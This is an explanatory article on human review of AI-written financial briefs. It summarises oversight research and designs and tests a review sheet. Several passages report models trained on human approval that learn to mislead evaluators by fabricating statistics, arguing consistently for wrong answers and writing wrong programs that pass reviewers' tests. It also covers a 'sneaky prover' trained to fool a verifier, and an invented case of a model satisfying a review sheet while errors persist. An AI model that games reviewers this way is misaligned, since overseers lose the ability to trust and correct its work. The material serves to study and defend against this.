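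Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The rest may have needed no changes, or raters may have copied them without checking. The number of reported flaws doesn't show which, because it rises whether or not the flaws are real.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues tested critiques of code with deliberately inserted bugs. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, caught many more of these bugs than human contractors did. The contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on a task, so a tight deadline doesn't explain the gap. Some of them lacked the specialist knowledge the code required.

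The AI critics also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone and caught a similar number of real ones. An invented bug might cause one false rejection in a single review, but if raters believed it during training, they would teach the model to avoid correct code.

### When training made wrong answers harder to reject

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training affects people's ability to check a model's work. It used two small language models, one that answered questions and one that wrote programs, and compared each before and after RLHF.

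For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to read an answer, the model's argument for it and a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens. Reading the whole passage at an ordinary speed would take about 15 minutes. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

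The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. The other imitated ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

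| | Questions, untimed judgements | Questions, Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs accepted, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people accepted their outputs more often. After training with the first reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The last row includes only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in accuracy can't explain the rise.

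Nine of the ten programming evaluators made more errors after the model was trained. Carelessness alone does not explain evaluators' errors, because they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

After training, the question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence, including statistics, and produced consistent arguments for wrong answers. Before training, its arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting another, which evaluators noticed. Training on approval can therefore remove self-contradiction, a warning sign that reviewers rely on.

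The programming model learned to get past the evaluators' tests. One of its wrong programs passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Its wrong programs also had a more tangled structure, so evaluators relied more on testing and less on reading the code.

The two reward models for questions raised false acceptance by almost the same amount, 24.1 and 23.5 points. One was based on ratings from Chatbot Arena users, who may spend only about a minute on each rating, while the other imitated people with no time limit. Giving raters more time may therefore not prevent the problem, although the two sets of ratings also differed in other ways. The experiment used models with about seven billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in those.

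Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy then rose, and false acceptance increased much less than with the other rewards. On the questions, evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure. The models therefore learned to mislead people mainly because they could earn the other rewards without being correct, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

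### When training made solutions easier to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers, so they knew whether each solution was right.

They call solutions checkable if two conditions hold. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Neither condition holds perfectly in practice, so training tries to come closer to both by repeating two steps:

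1. The verifier learns to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, including wrong ones from earlier rounds that were written to fool it.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that do.

Let *s* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The helpful prover's reward is

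- *s* if *s* is positive and the solution is right;
- −*s* if *s* is positive and the solution is wrong;
- −1 if *s* is zero or negative.

The scoring thus penalizes the helpful prover more for a wrong solution the more persuasive it is. The sneaky prover is scored by the same rule with right and wrong solutions swapped. The next verifier then trains on the sneaky prover's tricks, so a trick that works in one round is less likely to work in the next.

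The researchers asked 75 people to judge solutions, with a strict limit of 45 seconds per solution, and collected 15,983 judgements. They excluded four people who did no better than chance. As training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, people judged these solutions about as accurately as those the model wrote before this training, although the model had become much better at mathematics.

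In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model only to get the right answer. It became the most accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many errors when judging them. Training for checkability achieved about half of that model's gain in accuracy, and the researchers call the lost accuracy a legibility tax.

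So far, the method needs problems with known answers, and the researchers have tested it only on simple mathematics. It also worked badly when the verifier was extremely weak or as strong as the prover.

### What each experiment rewarded

The experiments by Wen and Kirchner seem to conflict, but they rewarded different things.

| What earned the reward | Model's accuracy | People's judgements under a time limit |
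|---|---|---|
| Predicted human approval, or passing two simple tests (Wen) | Barely changed | More wrong outputs accepted |
| Right answers only (Wen) | Rose | Much smaller rise in wrong outputs accepted |
| Right answers only (Kirchner) | Rose most | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Right solutions that convince a verifier trained against tricks (Kirchner) | Rose about half as much | About as accurate as before training |

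In the first row, a wrong answer that looks right gets the same reward as a right one. In the last row, the helpful prover loses reward for a persuasive wrong answer, and the verifier learns from the wrong answers it accepted. If only right answers are rewarded, a model gains nothing by misleading people or by writing clearly.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, whether or not the solution was right. With enough training, the prover could earn high scores while solving fewer than 20% of the problems. People's judgements did not improve significantly across three rounds. This result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. It is therefore only weak evidence that rewarding right answers is what makes solutions easier for people to check.

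Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose a way to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy. They first train a solver only to get the right answer, then train a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that weaker systems can check them. Because the solver doesn't have to write clearly, its accuracy need not suffer.

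The translator's output is much like a review summary prepared by a second model. When the solver is wrong, the translation must leave the mistake visible. A translator rewarded for convincing people could learn to hide mistakes, as the models in Wen's experiment did.

### When people know the AI is usually right

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple methods with people who knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and the AI's initial answers were right 75% of the time.

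In the first study, 192 people questioned an AI for about seven minutes per question. Their final accuracy was 71%, below the AI's 75%. The half who had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers did better when the AI was wrong, but their overall advantage (73% against 69%) was not significant in the planned analysis. Some people caught errors by getting the AI to contradict itself, which would fail against a model trained to be consistent, like the one in Wen's experiment.

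People had much more time in the second study, in which 106 freelancers researched 48 questions online for about 20 minutes each. All of them saw the AI's answer and reasons. Half also received a list of points to research that the same AI had written. For a translation into Lojban, one high-priority point was to look up the verbs that distinguished the two possible answers.

| | AI's answer only | With the AI's research list |
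|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 74% | 73% |
| First 67 people | 74% | 72% |
| Remaining 39 people | 74% | 75% |

The list did not help overall. Among the first 67 people, those with the list did significantly worse, but this exploratory result did not recur after the researchers changed the instructions and payments. Specialists judged that whenever the AI was wrong, at least one item on its list was likely to point a researcher in the right direction, but for many questions fewer than half of the items did.

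Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Neither group beat the 75% accuracy they would have had by accepting every answer. A developer who trained a model on such judgements would often reward its existing mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had done better than either did alone. They found that these people probably did well partly because they knew some answers the AI didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. A summary for reviewing a very capable AI's output must therefore save time and also supply knowledge the reviewer lacks.

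### When a model learns to satisfy the review summary

Suppose a company uses its reviewers' approvals to train the AI that writes the brief with nine figures. The reviewers use the earlier sheet, which leaves out operating income, so they can't check the three margins. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 drafts contain one error each before training, and the errors are spread evenly across the figures. Reviewers catch every error in the figures the sheet covers. Training removes 90% of those errors but none of the errors in the margins.

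| Per 1,000 drafts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the sheet covers | 67 | 7 |
| Errors the sheet doesn't cover | 33 | 33 |
| Coverage | 67% | 18% |
| Drafts rejected | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Errors that escape | 33 | 33 |

The model has improved, and reviewers reject far fewer drafts. But they miss as many errors as before, and the sheet has lost most of its value. The sheet's maker should measure coverage again after each change to the model, because a figure from old drafts may no longer apply.

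The example assumes that training has no effect on the margins, but training could make them worse, since the model isn't penalized for mistakes there. If the same model prepares the sheet, it could learn to choose evidence that wins approval and to use any format that makes reviewers more agreeable, such as the coloured highlights that led students to accept more wrong answers.

This pressure can arise without any training. Nakano and colleagues had WebGPT write 64 answers and kept the one that their reward model scored highest. People preferred the chosen answer to a single attempt 68% of the time. A company selects in the same way when it generates several drafts and keeps the one reviewers would most readily approve, or when it chooses between two AI models by their approval rates.

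Several precautions follow from these experiments. A program can copy the evidence from the filing and choose which lines to show based on the assignment, so that the model controls neither the text nor the selection. If the company trains on reviews, it can base the reward on figures that someone has checked against the filings. It can also collect wrong drafts that got past the reviewers, or have a model write some, and use them to revise the sheet, much as Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifier.

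The company also needs a measure of accuracy that isn't used in the reward. Someone with enough time could check a random sample of approved drafts against the complete filings. If approvals rise while accuracy in that sample stays the same, as happened in Wen's experiment, the model is probably getting better at passing the review rather than at writing the brief.

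## Building and testing a review sheet: a worked example

The evidence so far is enough to design a sheet for the nine-figure brief, but only a test can show whether the sheet works. The sheet in this example is for a reviewer who has three minutes. The companies, their figures and the error rates are invented.

### Counting the errors first

The maker should first count the errors in past drafts, because there may be too few to justify a review. In Lijo's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs of this kind without an error. If the briefs can be treated as independent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.1% of such drafts are wrong. Under Lijo's instructions, a full check of the nine figures takes 27 minutes and a missed error counts as 600 minutes, so checking everything would be worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. Because 2.1% is below that threshold, the review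 could stop under those assumptions.

A quicker check is worthwhile at lower error rates. If a three-minute review with a sheet catches 90% of errors, it saves time whenever more than 3/(0.9 × 600), or about 0.56%, of drafts are wrong, not counting the time to prepare the sheet. Showing that the error rate is below that would take about 540 drafts in a row without an error.

Other models make far more mistakes. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested how well ten language models, each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, could find figures in 90 recent US filings. The best model found only 84.5% of the available figures with evidence that a program could check.

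The maker then lists the ways a draft can be wrong. Lijo's five planted errors are a good start, and *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about company filings, adds another type of error, confusion over units and scale. The list should also include figures given without a source.

Each error needs an estimated loss. A revenue figure a thousand times too large may embarrass the company, but someone will probably notice it quickly. A six-month total in place of a quarterly one looks plausible and can affect a decision. The example assumes that the client relies less on net income, so it uses a loss of 300 minutes for a wrong net income and 600 for a wrong revenue or margin. These losses are judgements, and the people who use the brief should help to set them.

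### What software can settle

Nandula's models had to give a page number and a quotation for each figure. A program then checked that the model had seen the page, and that the quotation appeared there word for word and contained the figure. For the brief, the program should also check that each quotation comes from the right company's filing. It would then catch most swapped digits and figures from other companies. It can also recalculate the margins.

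Depending on the model and method, between 16 and 167 of every 1,000 answers passed all of these checks but were wrong. When the models answered without retries or extended reasoning, 57% of these errors had the right digits at the wrong scale, and 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column. The reviewer therefore still has to check units and periods.

A figure that fails a check should stay marked on the sheet even if the model tries again and the second attempt passes. In Nandula's tests, a retry raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. It significantly increased that number for four of the ten models, because a model can make a wrong figure pass by finding a line that contains it.

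Extended reasoning before answering worked better. All five of the ranked models that supported it had fewer wrong answers pass when they used it, and the reduction was significant for four. It also made the models write 8 to 67 times as much text, but that matters less when a program prepares the sheet overnight.

US filings also contain machine-readable tags that give each figure's value, unit, scale and period. Nandula used these tags as the answer key, and a program could use them to check most of the brief. This example doesn't use them, so that the method also works for documents without tags.

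### The smallest useful evidence

One of Nandula's cases shows that a quoted line containing a figure isn't enough evidence that the figure is right. The question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months ended September 30, 2025. The model quoted the right line, which contained four numbers, but answered −2,874 instead of 3,145. Its answer passed every check because −2,874 was also in the line.

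The quoted line alone can't settle such a case. Nandula suggests that a stronger checker could also require the column heading and the statement of units, and a reviewer needs all three too. The sheet should print the whole line, because a program that showed only one number would be choosing the column for the reviewer. A picture cut from the filing could show the line with its headings and units, so that no program has to match numbers to headings. Suggesting a picture is a judgement, since none of the studies here tested one.

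Checking a margin also requires the operating income line and the result of the division. In one of Lijo's experiments, the AI reviewer corrected all 20 errors whose lines it looked up and missed 16, all on lines it never opened. People may be less reliable, but the result supports showing the reviewer every line.

If the program finds no line, the sheet should show where the program searched, because the figure may still exist. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) describes 220 sampled filings for which four AI models all recorded no threshold in the loan conditions. AI readings of the full filings found a threshold in 16 of the 220, and all 16 omissions came from a rule that the four models shared.

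The sheet leaves out the AI's confidence and its argument for the figures because explanations made people accept more wrong answers in several experiments. Warning people to distrust the explanations might not be enough. Lijo cites work in which AI code reviewers detected problems again when researchers removed misleading descriptions, but not when researchers warned the reviewers about them. For a similar reason, the sheet has no green check marks for figures that passed the program's checks.

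### Which check comes first

The reviewer may run out of time, so the most valuable checks should come first. For each check, let *p* be the chance that the figure is wrong, *d* the chance that the check exposes the error and *c* the loss if it escapes. If an alarm leads to further work taking *e* minutes on average, and the check itself takes *t* seconds, the loss prevented per second is

(*pdc* − *e*)/*t*.

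The table assumes that each check exposes 90% of errors. Only a margin with no source leads to further work, a 30-minute review.

| Check | Chance of error | Loss if missed | Seconds | Minutes saved per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with no source | 20% | 600 min | 10 | 7.8 |
| Revenue | 1% | 600 min | 10 | 0.54 |
| Margin with a source | 1.5% | 600 min | 20 | 0.41 |
| Net income | 1% | 300 min | 10 | 0.27 |

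Checking a sourced margin prevents a loss of 8.1 minutes, compared with 5.4 for a revenue figure, but it takes twice as long, so the revenue check comes first.

If one margin has no source, the nine checks take 110 seconds. A slow reviewer might need twice as long for each. Working in this order, that reviewer would have only two net income figures left unchecked after three minutes, with an expected loss of about 5 minutes. Going company by company could leave the last company's net income and unsourced margin unchecked, with an expected loss of about 81 minutes. This order is not always the best, because when the next check won't fit in the time left, a shorter one further down might.

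### The finished sheet

| | Figure and units | Three months to June 30, 2026 | Three months to June 30, 2025 | Six months to June 30, 2026 | Six months to June 30, 2025 | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, operating margin | Operating income: no line found on pages 3–41 | – | – | – | 9.2% |
| 2 | B, revenue, $ millions | 1,300 | 1,210 | 2,600 | 2,390 | *Type first* |
| 3 | A, revenue, $ thousands | 842,300 | 801,500 | 1,655,900 | 1,580,200 | *Type first* |
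| 4 | C, revenue, $ millions | 415 | 398 | 822 | 781 | $415 million |
| 5 | B, operating income, $ millions | 182 (÷ 1,300 = 14.0%) | 163 | 351 | 318 | 14.0% |
| 6 | A, operating income, $ thousands | 96,900 (÷ 842,300 = 11.5%) | 90,100 | 188,800 | 175,400 | 11.5% |
| 7 | B, net income, $ millions | 130 | 118 | 252 | 229 | $130 million |
| 8 | A, net income, $ thousands | 67,400 | 60,900 | 130,200 | 118,700 | $67.4 million |
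| 9 | C, net income, $ millions | 29 | 31 | 55 | 60 | $29 million |

Each row has three buttons of equal size: "Keep", "Correct" and "Can't tell". None is selected in advance.

The reviewer starts with Company C's margin. The brief gives 9.2%, but the program found no operating income to support it, so the reviewer presses "Can't tell". For Company B's revenue, the reviewer finds the column for the three months to June 30, 2026, and types 1,300. The sheet then shows the brief's figure, 2,600, which is the planted error. The same number appears under "six months", which explains the mistake. The reviewer presses "Correct", and 1,300 replaces 2,600 without any more typing.

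A check that only looked for 2,600 somewhere in the quoted line would have passed it. A hurried reviewer comparing the draft with the line might also pass it, because 2,600 appears in both. Typing the number first requires the reviewer to choose a column before seeing the draft.

The sheet hides only two of the brief's figures, because answering first took about 14 extra seconds per puzzle in the alien-medicine experiment. With two figures hidden, the expected total is 138 seconds, which leaves 42 for checking anything that looks odd. The typed correction addresses the reluctance to object seen in the emissions-data experiment. The choice of ten-second target, number of hidden figures and button layout is based only on judgement.

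### A controlled test

The test should compare two groups with the same three-minute limit. Both receive the brief and the filings, but only one receives the sheet. Giving the other group only the brief would be too easy a test of the sheet.

About half the briefs should be wrong, so that there are enough cases to measure both false acceptance and false rejection. But people tend to miss rare targets, so the test will probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch at work, where fewer briefs are wrong. A follow-up with few wrong briefs would show how much the result depends on the error rate.

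The wrong briefs should contain three kinds of error:

- an error that the sheet exposes, such as a six-month revenue figure;
- an error outside the sheet, such as a sentence saying that Company A sold a division when it bought one;
- an error that the brief and the sheet share, such as a line that the program copied from the wrong filing.

Errors outside the sheet show whether it draws attention away from the rest of the brief. If the sheet raised the catch rate for the errors it covers from 45% to 70% but lowered the rate for the others from 45% to 20%, reviewers would catch more errors overall only if it covered more than half of all errors. Shared errors show whether reviewers ever question the sheet.

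Real errors make better test material than invented ones. Nandula published the models' outputs, which include 944 wrong answers that passed every check. A maker who must invent some errors can follow *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which inserted 15 kinds of error into financial documents, then had models and people filter the results. The mix of error types matters because Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of figures taken from another company but only 44% to 67% of each of the other types.

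A reviewer catches an error only by identifying the wrong figure or sentence. Rejecting a wrong brief because of a figure that is actually right doesn't count. The report should give four results for each group:

- the average time, separately for right and wrong briefs;
- the share of wrong briefs approved, separately for each kind of error;
- the share of right briefs refused;
- average confidence, separately for approved briefs that were right and wrong.

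Before the test starts, the maker should decide how large a fall in catches outside the sheet would be unacceptable.

### How many judgements the test needs

The size of the test depends mainly on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Zhang, Hwang and Nam's HANSEL experiment measured how often people gave the correct final answer when the agent was wrong. They did so in 60.7% of cases with source links and 67.9% with HANSEL, but each figure came from only 28 judgements.

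Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two catch rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

judgements of wrong briefs. The number 7.85 combines the chosen power and significance level. For a rise from 60.7% to 67.9%, *n* is about 690, or roughly 25 times what HANSEL had. A rise from 45% to 60%, the difference between the two methods at three minutes in the earlier invented example, would need only about 170.

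The formula treats every judgement as independent, but someone who is careful with one brief tends to be careful with the others. If each person judges *m* wrong briefs and those judgements have a correlation of *r*, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten wrong briefs each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 1,310 judgements from 131 people. With ten right briefs mixed in, each person would work for an hour, and the two groups together would work for about 262 hours. Having everyone use both methods, on different briefs, would usually reduce that total.

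The analysis must also account for who made each judgement. In Lijo's simulation with 16 workers, 95% intervals calculated without doing this contained the true value only 88% of the time. Calculating them by leaving out one worker at a time raised the rate to 95%.

The calculation applies separately to each kind of error. A test with 690 errors that the sheet covers and 30 that it doesn't could detect a benefit for the first kind but miss a serious loss on the second. The test should also use many different errors of each kind.

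### Planting errors in daily work

Most employers can't run a test that large, but they can collect judgements over months by planting errors in live work. Airports already do this. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image. If not, the bag goes for further inspection.

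Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Planted images appeared in 2.9% of bags. Screeners who found more of them also did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. However, screeners found planted images more often than real items, so the scores are useful for comparing screeners but overstate how many real threats they catch.

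A fair score also needs many planted cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, and reaching that level took an average of 214 images. Once screeners found about 90% of the planted images, their scores became too similar, so even more images were needed. At that point, the airport should replace the easy images.

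If 2.9% of briefs contain a planted error, a reviewer who checks 20 briefs a day would take 172 working days to see 100 briefs with planted errors. At 10%, it would take 50 days. An employer with few reviewers should therefore start by pooling their results and using them to judge the sheet rather than individual reviewers.

Planted cases may also improve detection, though the evidence is mixed. In the fourth experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 81 people searched for rare letters among similar ones. Adding trials that contained targets raised detection of the other targets from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false alarms. But in another experiment in the paper, people got no better at finding a kind of target that the added trials never included. The employer should therefore plant every kind of error on the list, including some outside the sheet.

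Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found less benefit. They compared planting targets with having two people examine every image. In their second experiment, which used shapes resembling tumours, planting targets increased both correct detections and false alarms without clearly improving people's ability to tell targets from non-targets. The experiments had few participants, none of them radiologists. Still, planting errors is better established as a way to measure review than as a way to improve it.

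Planted errors must also look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% contained visible faults or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Reviewers would likewise recognize a planted figure if it were in the wrong font. Reusing errors from past drafts avoids much of this problem.

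The employer should tell reviewers about the practice and explain each planted error as soon as the reviewer has decided on the brief. The system must keep the original draft, have the reviewer check it again without the planted error, and send only that version on for use. Planted errors test only for the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant, so the employer still needs to audit approved briefs at random.

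### When a brief needs a longer review

If a longer review takes 30 minutes and catches 90% of the remaining errors, each causing a loss of 600 minutes, it is worthwhile when the remaining chance of an error is above 30/(0.9 × 600), or about 5.6%. Company C's unsourced margin has a 20% chance of error, so it warrants a longer review. The other eight figures don't need one once the reviewer has completed every check, which lowers the chance of an error from about 9% to about 1%.

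Based on this threshold, a brief should go to a longer review if:

- a figure has no source, or the reviewer still can't tell whether it is right;
- the reviewer finds a serious problem that the sheet doesn't cover;
- the reviewer corrects two or more figures, since they may share a cause that affects others.

The rule about two corrections is a judgement. The employer should record how often corrected briefs contain further errors, then replace the rule with one based on that record. Running out of time does not by itself justify a 30-minute review. If only the three net income figures remain unchecked, it is better to take another 30 seconds to finish them.

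Low confidence could be another reason, but only if the controlled test shows that people are less confident when they approve wrong briefs. For especially important briefs, two people could review independently and send disagreements to a third, as Chen and Howe describe in an Australian breast-screening programme. The second reviewer would be less useful if both reviewers tended to miss the same errors.

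If one brief in ten needs 30 extra minutes, the average review time doubles from three minutes to six. The employer has to provide that time and must not penalise reviewers for pressing "Can't tell". If the brief has to go out before anyone can finish the longer review, it should leave out Company C's margin or mark it as unconfirmed.
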